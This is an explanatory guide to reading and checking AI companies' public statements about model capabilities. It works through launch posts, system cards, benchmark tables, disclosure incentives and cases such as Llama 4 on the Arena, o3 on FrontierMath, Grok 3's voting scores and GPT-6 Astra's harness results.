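# AI companies' public statements about model capabilities: how to check them and hold the companies to account

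## What a capability statement is and how to take one apart

A capability statement is a public statement by an AI company about what one of its models can or cannot do, including how dangerous the model could be. These models, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, are large programs trained on text, images and other data. Companies make these statements often because they need customers and usually investors, and because governments want to know how a new model might be misused. Outsiders can try the finished product if the company sells it to them, but they mostly cannot see internal test results or unreleased versions, so they depend on the developer's word for much of what they believe about a model.

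Judging that word takes close reading first, then some knowledge of how people test AI and of the law on what companies may tell investors and customers. Many capability statements claim less than they seem to, and a few claim nothing that anyone could check.

### Where the statements appear

Most people learn about a new model from the launch post, an article on the company's website that journalists then summarize. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the launch post for two models released on November 9, 2026, opens with achievements from testing, including three working electronic devices designed from scratch and two solved problems in black hole physics. Some launches also include a video or live demonstration for the same broad audience.

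Companies usually publish a table of benchmark scores near the launch post. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Engineers and corporate buyers read these tables to choose between products. The company chooses which benchmarks to include. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, has a table covering fourteen benchmarks. For the previous model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave the outside evaluation group METR the model's scores on 212 benchmarks (METR 2026).

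The system card (or model card) is the technical document a developer publishes with a model to report tests of its abilities and risks. Its readers are researchers, regulators and a few commentators. It can also include outside opinions, which the developer may have had a chance to edit. For the Mythos 5.2 card, METR (2026) drafted its own summary, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

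Executives speak to a wider public in interviews. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), for example, Anthropic's Dianne Penn described the safety testing of an earlier model, Fable 5, in about a sentence and gave no results. Testimony goes to legislators, who may base laws on it, while filings and earnings calls go to shareholders, who can sue over them.

The same word can mean different things to these audiences. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) uses "reasoning" as one of its examples. In the technical literature on "chain-of-thought" methods, the word means that a model produces intermediate text before its final answer, and "improved reasoning" means higher scores on standard benchmarks. A newspaper reader takes it to mean something closer to thinking. The paper argues that a company benefits from the everyday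 meaning and can fall back on the narrow one when challenged. It adds that this can happen without anyone intending it, which seems right, so it helps to find out which meaning the evidence supports before arguing about whether the statement is true.

### Four ways to be wrong

An overstatement presents a model as more capable than the evidence supports. An understatement presents it as less capable, or less dangerous, than the company's own evidence supports. A company can understate by leaving something out. It can overstate or understate both usefulness and danger, so there are four possible errors.

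The familiar kind of misleading capability statement exaggerates how useful a product is. Bloomberg Government's *Overpromising Gen AI's Abilities Creates a Pitfall for Companies* (2025), an article by securities lawyers, describes a pending suit in which investors in the data company Innodata allege that its advertised AI platform was "rudimentary software".

Companies have little reason to undersell a product, but a poor test can make a model look less capable than it is. Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, extra computation or further training. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 twice on a set of freelance projects. The model completed 1.7% of them acceptably when it worked through a command line, and 0.8% when it operated a computer through its screen. They put the higher figure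 in their main results. Anyone who saw only the lower one would have thought the model about half as capable as it was. In a test for dangerous abilities, weak elicitation would make a model look safer than it is.

People can overstate a model's danger simply by leaving out a label. In the Fable 5.2 column of its product-page table, Anthropic gives 76.3% for a cybersecurity benchmark, with a note that the score is Mythos 5.2's. Fable has safeguards that block or limit such work, so anyone who repeats the number as Fable's overstates the dangerous ability its users can normally access. A company might also be tempted to exaggerate danger on purpose, since a model that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful. Outsiders would struggle to catch the exaggeration if they could not use the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out, for example, that Anthropic did not release Mythos 5 publicly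 and that independent testers could not evaluate it.

An accusation that a company has understated a model's danger may depend on the company's safety framework, its published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and which safeguards they trigger. Anthropic's framework includes thresholds for biological weapons and for models that act autonomously. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the higher biological threshold but objects to its decision that the model had not crossed one of the autonomy thresholds. The objection relies on a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. In its earlier summary for the system card, METR was unsure but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate such work. Speeding up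 research is different from automating it, so much of this dispute is about where the autonomy threshold lies.

| | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|
| **Usefulness** | Innodata's AI platform, as its investors tell it | GPT-5 on freelance projects, when tested with the weaker set-up |
| **Danger** | Fable 5.2 on cybersecurity, if someone quotes the Mythos 5.2 score as its own | Mythos 5.2 on autonomy, according to Mowshowitz |

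Only the GPT-5 entry is a measured error, and the researchers caught it themselves. The Fable entry is a mistake that a hasty reader could make. Innodata's investors and Mowshowitz make accusations, which are hard for outsiders to settle because the company usually holds the evidence.

### Facts, opinions, forecasts and praise

Before testing a statement, it helps to know whether it states a fact or an opinion. "Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%" is a statement of fact, because it is already true or false and records exist that would show which. An opinion is a judgement on which informed people could disagree given the same evidence. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (roughly, from a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend) as "low rather than very low", and gave recent incidents in its cybersecurity tests as a reason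 for the change. No measurement can settle whether "low" is the right rating, but a critic can still ask whether the company really holds that view, what the view is based on, and whether the company knows of facts that count against it.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it told Axios that it expected the model to refuse fewer harmless requests as testing went on. This is a forecast, so it could turn out to be wrong without having been dishonest.

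Then there is praise too vague to check, which lawyers call puffery. "Next generation of intelligence", from the Fable 5.2 product page, is a fair specimen. Courts do draw this line in practice. In a case against the lending company Upstart, according to Bloomberg Government, a federal court in Ohio treated the description of an AI model as a "fairly magical thing" as loose optimism, but held that investors could sue over its "significant advantage" over models built on traditional credit scores. The second phrase is hardly precise. It does name a rival, though, and that gave the court something to verify. (What puffery and forecasts mean for a lawsuit is a matter for securities law.)

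Companies often mix these kinds of statement. On its Fable 5.2 page, Anthropic calls the model its "strongest lead agent" and says that in the company's testing it could "run ambiguous engineering work for days". The first phrase is close to praise. The second sounds like a fact, but readers also need to know how often the model did this and whether the work was correct. The claim that the model can do it would be true even if it succeeded only once in fifty attempts.

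### The six parts of a testable claim

A claim can be proved wrong only if it specifies the system, the task, the conditions, the measure, what the result is compared with, and the date. If any of these is missing, readers fill it in themselves, usually in the company's favor.

Anthropic's figure for Fable 5.2 on the Remote Labor Index is a good one to practice on, because a reader can find most of the six parts. The product page gives the figure in one cell of a table, as "41.3%" with "High effort" beside it.

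The system is Claude Fable 5.2 with its safeguards on. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable's safeguards pass many questions about biology and cybersecurity to weaker models. Several rows of the table report results for Mythos, so a Fable customer who skims it may expect abilities that the safeguards will withhold. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing firm Artificial Analysis tested the earlier Fable 5, the weaker model took over on roughly 8% of tasks, and evaluators disagreed about how to count such cases. The effect on freelance projects is probably small, because a request for something like a jewellery render should not trigger the safeguards. Anthropic has also mixed up the two names. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections, and in another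 place corrected the effort level at which the model had done best.

The task is a set of 240 freelance projects that the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI put together. Each has a client's brief, the input files and a human professional's finished work. The projects include 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements, audio editing and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Mazeika and colleagues started from the 64 categories of work on the freelance platform Upwork and ended with 23. They left out physical work, team jobs, work that requires talking to the client, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a site's search ranking.

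The conditions include "High effort", a setting for how much computation the model spends on a problem. It is not the top setting, since another row of the same table has Fable 5.2 at "Xhigh". A footnote says that scores are at each model's highest available effort unless marked otherwise, so the rival models in this row presumably ran at their highest settings, and the choice of "High" does not obviously favour Fable 5.2. The setting does matter to a buyer. *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026), from the French trade publication LeMagIT, found the model strong but expensive at high effort and less effective at medium and low. Tools matter as well, but the product page does not describe them and refers readers to the system card for its methods. For comparison, when the index's own makers tested Fable 5 in July 2026, they allowed up to 24 hours and $150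 per project, a desktop computer with more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent to criticise the work and send it back for revision. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* says this was to avoid understating what the models could do.

The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which human judges find the AI's work at least as good as the professional's, meaning that a reasonable client would accept it. In the original study, three people judged each project and the majority decided. Anthropic does not say on the product page who judged its run. This matters because the Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge and got a rate of 17.9% for GPT-5.5, compared with 6.25% from human judges.

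The 41.3% score is itself a comparison with a single professional's finished work on each project. It is also set beside the scores of the models in the neighbouring columns: 17.9% for Fable 5.1, 21.3% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. People will also compare it with the 2.5% that the best system scored in October 2025. That rise is far too large to be an illusion, but the tools and budgets improved along with the models, so better models don't account for all of it.

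Scores sometimes change after publication. *AI打工大排行* (新智元, 2026) reports that Fable 5 first scored 16.1% on this index, based on 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls had interrupted the testing. As of November 9, 2026, the Center for AI Safety lists the score as 15.8%.

In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2, at high effort, produced acceptable work on about two in five of a varied set of freelance projects, roughly twice the rate it listed for the next best model. If human judges following the original rules graded the work, the result means that paying clients would have accepted those projects.

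The index score doesn't support the claim that "AI can do 41% of jobs." The index tests projects, but most jobs also include finding out what the client wants, working with colleagues and dealing with whatever comes up, and the index leaves out the first two by design. Its makers warn that even a model scoring 100% might do worse than people on the kinds of work they excluded. They also didn't sample jobs across the economy, or even all remote work. Readers may also take 41% to be a share of the work or of the wages, but it is a share of projects, which count equally whatever their size. In the 2025 study, the best system completed 2.5% of the projects but earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or about 1.2% of the money. The word "can" also suggests that an employer would know in advance which projects to hand over. The score doesn't show which ones the AI will complete, so somebody still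 has to check them all.

A trial on ordinary office work gave a less favourable result. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including Fable 5.2, on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its own employees. This is one employer with its own standard, so the result does not refute the 41.3%, but it does show how much the answer depends on which work is chosen and who judges it. The opposite headline, "AI fails at 59% of jobs", would be wrong for the same reasons, and it would also treat one model's score with one set of tools as the limit of what AI can do.

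## Finding where a misstatement entered

If a newspaper reported that AI can do 41% of jobs, the mistake would probably be the newspaper's, because Anthropic published a score on freelance projects. Often it is harder to tell who made the mistake. An evaluation team runs a test and writes it up for the system card. Someone in communications copies a sentence from the card into the launch post, an executive repeats it from memory, and a reporter summarizes it all by the evening. Each of them shortens the finding a little. A reader can locate the error by putting the versions in order and looking for the earliest one that goes beyond what the test showed.

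### From the test to the headline

Anthropic's claim about Claude Mythos Preview is a good case to trace because people later checked it. Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026, and restricted its use to organizations that would look for security flaws in important software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic security researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) called the model "strikingly capable" at such work. Anthropic said it had found thousands of serious flaws, "including some in every major operating system and web browser" (quoted in TechYes, *Anthropic project glasswing cybersecurity*, 2026).

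"Thousands" was an estimate. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch*, expert contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in about 90% of them, and Anthropic extrapolated from those results. The company disclosed this, but not in the sentence about "thousands".

Tom's Hardware ran the headline "Anthropic's latest AI model identifies 'thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities' in 'every major operating ...". (A zero-day is a flaw that the software's developers do not yet know about.) The headline lacks the words "including some", so a hasty reader will take it to mean thousands in each. The quoted phrases differ slightly from the sentence above, so they may come from another passage by Anthropic, in which case the company wrote the ambiguous version itself. An interview with The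 Verge did not clear this up, because Newton Cheng, who led the cybersecurity work, declined to give details beyond the published examples.

A later count allows a rough check. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of its findings high or critical. The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* reports that reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. About 91% were real flaws, but reviewers confirmed only 62% as high or critical. If the rest are similar, around 3,900 of the 6,202 deserve the rating. So "thousands" was about right, but the severity ratings were less reliable than they had seemed from the first 198.

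Other findings go wrong earlier, because an evaluation team can pick its best run to report. Suppose a model has an even chance of passing each of 100 tasks. Most single runs will score between 45 and 55, and the best of ten will typically score about 58. The 58 is a real result, but a customer should expect 50. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, recalls a cruder case in which the Chinese company Baidu cheated on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet to get a better number for its marketing.

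The next detail to be left out is usually the test conditions. Academics omit them too, even with no product to sell. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited 18,574 papers that test language models. Many recent models have a "reasoning" setting that can change the result substantially, yet only about 21% of the full-text papers on such models, and 2% of the abstracts, disclosed whether it was on. Companies may also be getting worse at disclosing test conditions. Gringras and Salahshoor note that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on disclosure, has fallen from 58 to 40.

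A launch post summarizes a system card roughly as an abstract summarizes a paper, and caveats tend to get lost in the summary. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate how strongly journal articles stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the claims tended to be stronger in the abstract and conclusion than in the discussion. The size of the effect is uncertain because a language model did the rating, but the direction is unsurprising. Other researchers have measured similar exaggeration in press releases about health studies.

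The comparison can also change, typically from "best on average" to "best". A model that scores 70 on four tasks and 95 on a fifth averages 75. It ranks above a rival that scores 72 on four tasks and 80 on the fifth, although the rival is better at four of the five. Oh (2026), in *Position*, checked for this problem among the top models on ten public leaderboards. Oh tested whether the leader's margin was more than trivial relative to the variation between tasks, whether it won on more than 60% of tasks, and whether it would still lead if any 20% of the tasks were removed. In more than half of the comparisons, the leader failed at least one check. Failing one of the three is not strong evidence against a model's lead, but claims of "state of the art" are often based only on a better average.

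Executives and the people who write for them often use a broader word than the test supports. The double meanings of "reasoning" and "agent" are examples of what LaCroix and colleagues call "glosslighting". Technically, an AI agent is a loop in which a program generates text, calls tools, stores the results and repeats until it reaches a stopping point. Google describes agents in terms of reasoning, planning and a degree of autonomy. Calling an agent a mere loop can also mislead, because it leaves out how much work the loop gets done. The ambiguity of "alignment" matters more for safety. A legislator may think an aligned model shares human values, when the developer has measured only something narrower, such as how well the model matches the preferences people expressed in training.

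The most common overreach is to write "AI" when only particular models were tested. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts they audited draw conclusions about AI in general from such tests. In their hypothetical example, a study of a small, cheap model with reasoning turned off becomes the headline "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". Small changes in wording also matter. In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used 10,641 claims from machine-learning papers to train a model that scores how far a claim goes beyond its evidence, from 0 to 1. When they reworded one paper's claim without changing the evidence, a version with "formally prove" scored 0.85 and one with "our observations suggest" scored 0.1. Their human check of the scoring covered only 30 claims, so a high score is mainly a reason to read the claim again.

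Finally, an accurate statement can become outdated. Among the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could place on a general index of ability, the median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one publicly available at the time, or about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But they had to estimate most of the test dates, and among the 746 papers that gave a date, the gap was only 3.52 points. Old results mostly make AI look weaker than it is. Old statements on a company's own pages can either overstate or understate a model's abilities, since new safeguards may remove an ability reported with an old score, and an update may add a dangerous one that was ruled out in an old system card.

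### What pushes each way

Companies attract capital, customers and recruits more easily if their models sound strong. Thais describes a "novelty trap", in which investors expect quick returns and developers respond by exaggerating how new their work is and playing down its safety problems. Sales staff face the same temptation. Thais cites Amazon, whose sales material misrepresented how police could use its face-recognition software. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) adds that as more people use AI, firms gain more from cues that make a product seem trustworthy than from information that would let users check it.

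A company's reasons to understate what its model can do mostly concern danger. A model that sounds dangerous attracts regulators, and a written finding of danger may later help a plaintiff show that the company knew about it. If a company judges that its model has crossed a threshold in its own safety framework, it must add safeguards, which cost money and can delay a release. The company usually makes that judgement itself, as the argument over Mythos 5.2's autonomy threshold showed.

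Secrecy is another reason, because competitors respond to news. OpenAI reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models how such responses affect safety warnings. In the model, a lab has found verifiable evidence that its system is dangerous. If it publishes, outsiders can patch the weakness, which helps the lab too, since an accident would hurt the whole industry. But a rival may also conclude that the lab is ahead, and speed up. This harms an advanced lab more, because it has a lead to lose, so advanced labs stay silent more often.

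Some invented numbers illustrate Ding's model. Suppose 60% of labs with a dangerous finding are advanced, and the rival gains from speeding up if the chance that it faces an advanced lab is at least one half. If the rival speeds up, an advanced lab loses 2 units and any other lab loses 1. A warning is worth 2 units to the lab that publishes it, and preparing one uses up between 0 and 10. In equilibrium, advanced labs publish 10% of their dangerous findings, other labs publish 15%, and the rival speeds up after half of all warnings. If a government subsidy raises the value of a warning to 3 units, the publication rates rise to 15% and 22.5%, but the rival speeds up after three-quarters of warnings. Ding has no data on the size of these effects and leaves out the benchmark scores that companies often publish beside a warning. Still, the model gives a reason to worry that the labs with the most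 to warn about will be the least likely to publish warnings.

### Whether warnings are advertising

Even so, some companies loudly announce danger, and critics suspect that fear sells. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the presentation of Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing", and Tom's Hardware called it a sales pitch. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts and then worries about them. He discussed the idea in Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* repeats an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Meta benefits when investors believe its advertising works like a mind-control ray, so a critic who warns about the ray helps Meta make its pitch.

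Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025), in *Dead Zone of Accountability*, object that criti-hype focuses on models that work too well when many systems still fail at basic tasks. That complaint is fair for face-recognition systems that lead to false arrests, but it poorly describes Mythos Preview, which found real flaws in software that other people maintain.

The usual reply to the charge that the warning was marketing is that it cost Anthropic money. The company kept the model off general sale, and Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that it gave its partners $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic had never before published a model card for a model it was not selling.

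These sacrifices are weaker evidence than they look. Credits cost a company less than their list price, and the partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, are exactly the customers an AI company would like to impress. A bluffing company would also have given up less by withholding its model, because a mediocre model is worth less than an excellent one. Giving the model to large engineering teams is stronger evidence, because they could have exposed a bluff by reporting that the model did not work.

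A company can profit from a warning that is true, so the results are better evidence than the motive. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives figures as of May 22, 2026. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of the model's 23,019 findings and confirmed 1,726 as real. Nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed the other 21,119. The people who maintain the software had acknowledged 1,451 of the 1,596 reports they received. The warning was largely right about the ability to find flaws, and it was probably good marketing too.

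### Why silence is hard to read

When outsiders cannot rely on what a company says, they can under some conditions learn from what it leaves out, as the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom 2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman who brings a chart on which one model has lower lifetime costs, which will lead a wary buyer to wonder about the charts he did not bring.

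Suppose five labs have models with reliability scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Each lab can prove its score at no cost, and buyers pay a price equal to the score they expect. If all five keep quiet, buyers expect the average, which is 60. The labs at 80 and 100 would earn more by publishing, so they publish. Buyers now know that a silent lab has 20, 40 or 60, and they offer 40. The lab at 60 then publishes, the offer falls to 30, and the lab at 40 publishes too. The last lab gets 20 whether it publishes or not. Economists call this unravelling, and if it worked for AI, nobody would need to force companies to disclose.

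Buyers cannot treat silence as a sign of a bad result when they do not know whether the seller has run the test. Suppose there are ten labs, two each at scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and only one of each pair has run the test. Buyers offer each lab a price equal to the score they expect it to have. The five untested labs have nothing to publish, and buyers cannot tell them from labs hiding a bad score. The tested labs at 20 and 40 therefore do best by staying silent, because the seven silent labs average about 51, and buyers offer them that much. Similarly, when an AI company publishes nothing about whether its model can help with biological weapons, outsiders often cannot tell whether it got a bad result or never ran the test. Requiring labs to list the tests they have run, even without the results, would remove much of this uncertainty.

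The argument also depends on evidence that outsiders can check. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) formally distinguishes such evidence from what economists call cheap talk. With verifiable disclosure, what a sender can show depends on the truth, so a lab whose true score is 40 cannot prove a score of 80. In cheap talk, any sender can send any message. Any company can say "our model is safe", and if every company wants the public to believe that, the public learns nothing from hearing it. Cheap talk can be informative when speaker and listener want nearly the same thing, as when a lab warns its own customers about a fault that would embarrass them both. An internal score for an unreleased model is closer to cheap talk than to verifiable evidence until someone outside the company can repeat the test.

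Whether a result is bad news can also depend on the audience. In the example, everyone wants a higher score, but a high score on a test of hacking ability may please an investor and alarm a regulator. If a company doesn't publish its score, the investor's worst guess is that the model is weak, and the regulator's is that it is dangerous. No single score can dispel both suspicions, so the company may prefer not to publish one. Publishing can also harm a company in ways outsiders don't know about, such as by giving away a method. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that uncertainty about these harms can lead firms to systematically disclose their bad news, so what a company leaves out isn't necessarily worse than what it publishes.

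Even where the conditions hold, people may not be suspicious enough of silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment in which senders chose whether to reveal information to receivers. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers underestimated how bad the withheld news was, unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Buyers of AI models rarely get such feedback, because they seldom learn what a company decided not to publish.

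### Mistake, carelessness or intent

Finding the step where a claim went wrong does not show why it went wrong, because honest error, carelessness and intent to mislead can all produce the same sentence on a launch page. Someone who made an honest error did the normal checks and believed the statement. Someone careless skipped a check that would have caught the problem. Someone who misleads on purpose knows that the statement is false or will give a false impression.

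Carelessness is probably common, partly because of how people divide the work. Kou and colleagues describe a belief that machine-learning researchers are responsible for how their models perform but not for what they claim the models will do for society. A company can divide responsibility similarly, with evaluators responsible for the test, the communications team for the wording, and possibly nobody for making sure the wording matches the results.

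Dated records are the best evidence for telling these apart. If an evaluation team ran ten tests, the logs will show whether the published score was the average or the best. Drafts will show whether a caveat was missing from the start or whether someone who had read the system card deleted it. An email warning an executive that a number was wrong, sent before the executive repeated it in public, would rule out honest error. (Proving intent in court has its own rules.)

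Outsiders rarely have such records, so they look for patterns in the errors. If honest mistakes were equally likely to help or hurt a company, the chance of ten in a row helping it would be about one in a thousand. Such a run would be good evidence of bias but not of lying, because people check unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones and so catch more of the errors that hurt them.

Outsiders can also look at how a company responds once it knows about an error. Anthropic fixed the mixed-up model names in its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within two days, which is consistent with an honest mistake or mild carelessness. If a company leaves an error on a sales page for months after someone has pointed it out, it is choosing to mislead, even if the error was originally accidental.

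## Checking a benchmark score

Two honest testers often get very different benchmark scores for what looks like the same model on the same test, and the checker has to find out what differed. This happens even though a score should be the easiest capability statement to check, because it is a number and other people can run the same test. Confirming the model and the test first and leaving the statistics until last saves time, because a mismatch in either the model or the test can make every later check pointless.

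### The same model on the same test

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a rating of 1417 on the Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Arena ratings work like chess ratings, so a 100-point lead means voters should prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time. Meta's rating was high enough for second place, but it came from an experimental chat version that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the model people could download. When the Arena's operators added the downloadable model, it ranked around 32nd.

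Meta said that it experiments with many custom variants and that this one also did well on the Arena. Its announcement had used the word "experimental", so the statement was accurate if read closely. The Arena's operators replied that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to please voters, and they changed their rules.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the Arena before the Llama 4 launch. A developer could test many variants this way and publish only the best rating, and readers of the leaderboard could not see that it had. As with the best of ten runs, the luckiest of 27 equally good variants will score above its true rating, typically by about twice the standard error (the usual size of a chance error). If the standard error is 10 points, the published rating will typically be about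 20 points too high. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the paper, and some of its authors worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta, but neither fact changes the arithmetic of picking the best of 27.

OpenAI's o3 is a harder case because several things changed at once. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems that Epoch AI built and keeps mostly private. The Decoder reported that the previous best was 2.0%. OpenAI released o3 to customers on April 16, 2025. Two days later, Epoch AI published its own test of the released model, which scored about 10%.

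OpenAI had given part of the explanation in advance. In December, Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said that the company got its figure "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model used a lot of computation on each problem (Candid.Technology, *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*). The December model was also a prerelease version (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). OpenAI also said that the version it released was "tuned for speed" (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*).

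The test had also changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a page on its methods, says that OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used a later set of 290. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means about 45 were solved. If the later set contained the earlier one, a model that solved those 45 and failed all 110 new problems would still score almost 16%. In that case, the new problems cannot explain the whole fall to 10%, and most of the gap probably came from the model and the computation it used.

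OpenAI's number was probably accurate for a system that nobody could buy. Chen's remark about the settings was fair warning to specialists, but most people remembered "o3" and "25%", so in April they could reasonably have expected the product called o3 to match that score.

### How many tries the model had

Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving a problem on each independent try. Researchers call this single-try rate pass@1. The chance that the model fails four times in a row is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13%, so it succeeds at least once in four tries 87% of the time (pass@4). The chance that it succeeds on all four is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or less than 3% (pass^4). All three rates describe the same model, so a company that doesn't label its score could report 87% instead of 40%.

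The 87% applies to a single problem. On a whole test, a model that averages 40% might always solve the same 40 problems in every hundred and never solve the rest, so extra tries would not raise its score. Its four-try score could therefore be anything from 40% to 87%. Nobody can convert a four-try score into a single-try score without seeing the separate results.

An at-least-once score is a fair measure when there is an easy way to identify the right answer, such as a proof checker or a set of tests for code. A customer who asks a model for a legal opinion four times has no easy way to tell which of the four is right.

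Majority voting is another way to use many tries, and it needs no answer key. The tester asks the same question many times, usually 64, and submits the answer the model gave most often. (Charts label this "cons@64", for consensus.) Voting helps because a model's mistakes often differ from one try to the next. If the right answer turns up in 40% of the tries and no wrong answer in more than 10%, then 64 tries will contain about 26 copies of the right answer and at most about 6 of any wrong one, so the right answer will almost certainly win. If the model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one, voting makes the result worse, because it discards the occasional right answer.

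Voting can have a large effect on the score for a whole test. On a 100-question test, a model's most common answer might be right on 80 questions, appearing 60% of the time on each. On the other 20, its most common answer is wrong, and it gives the right one only 20% of the time. With one try per question, it will average 48 + 4 = 52 correct answers. With enough votes per question, it will score 80.

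The dispute over Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was about comparing scores based on different numbers of tries. xAI's launch post, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), reported 93.3% on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. The post said this was "with our highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)", which means the model answered each question 64 times and its most common answer was scored. But the post's chart put the Grok scores beside a single-try score of 86.6% for OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* reports that on a single try Grok 3 scored 77.3% and the smaller Grok 3 mini scored 82%. Both scores were below o3-mini's, as an OpenAI employee pointed out on X.

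Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, answered that xAI was only copying OpenAI's practice. OpenAI had published charts with voting scores, but, as Data Phoenix notes, it had given the advantage of voting to its older model, o1, to show that the newer one beat it anyway. xAI gave the advantage to the model it was selling, so Babuschkin's defense is weak, although xAI did publish the single-try figures that exposed the problem. The choice of measure even changes which Grok model is better. The mini scores higher on a single try, 82 to 77.3, but lower with voting, 90.8 to 93.3.

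### Computation, tools and who ran the test

A model takes a test inside a harness, the software that passes it the questions, decides which tools it can use and manages what it remembers. The harness can matter a lot, as results on ARC-AGI-3 show. This benchmark, run by the nonprofit ARC Prize, consists of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for two harnesses. The standard one lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The other, which ARC Prize calls a Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

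| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

With the standard harness, raising the reasoning setting from medium to maximum adds 24 points, but with the adapter it hardly matters. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the adapter run scored 96.7% even with reasoning switched off. The runs that did worse also cost more, because a model that plays badly takes more moves and each move costs money. So a high cost is a poor guide to how hard a company tried to get a high score.

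OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens with the 99.9% and does not mention a harness in that sentence. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's researchers had defended the company's set-up in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), saying that the official harness had made the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, look weaker than it was. They have a point, because developers who build on OpenAI's software can turn those settings on, and for them 99.9% is closer to what the product can do. The 62.7% is more useful for choosing between OpenAI and a rival, because it comes from the same minimal interface that ARC Prize gives every model. Constantin's headline goes too far, since 62.7% was itself a record.

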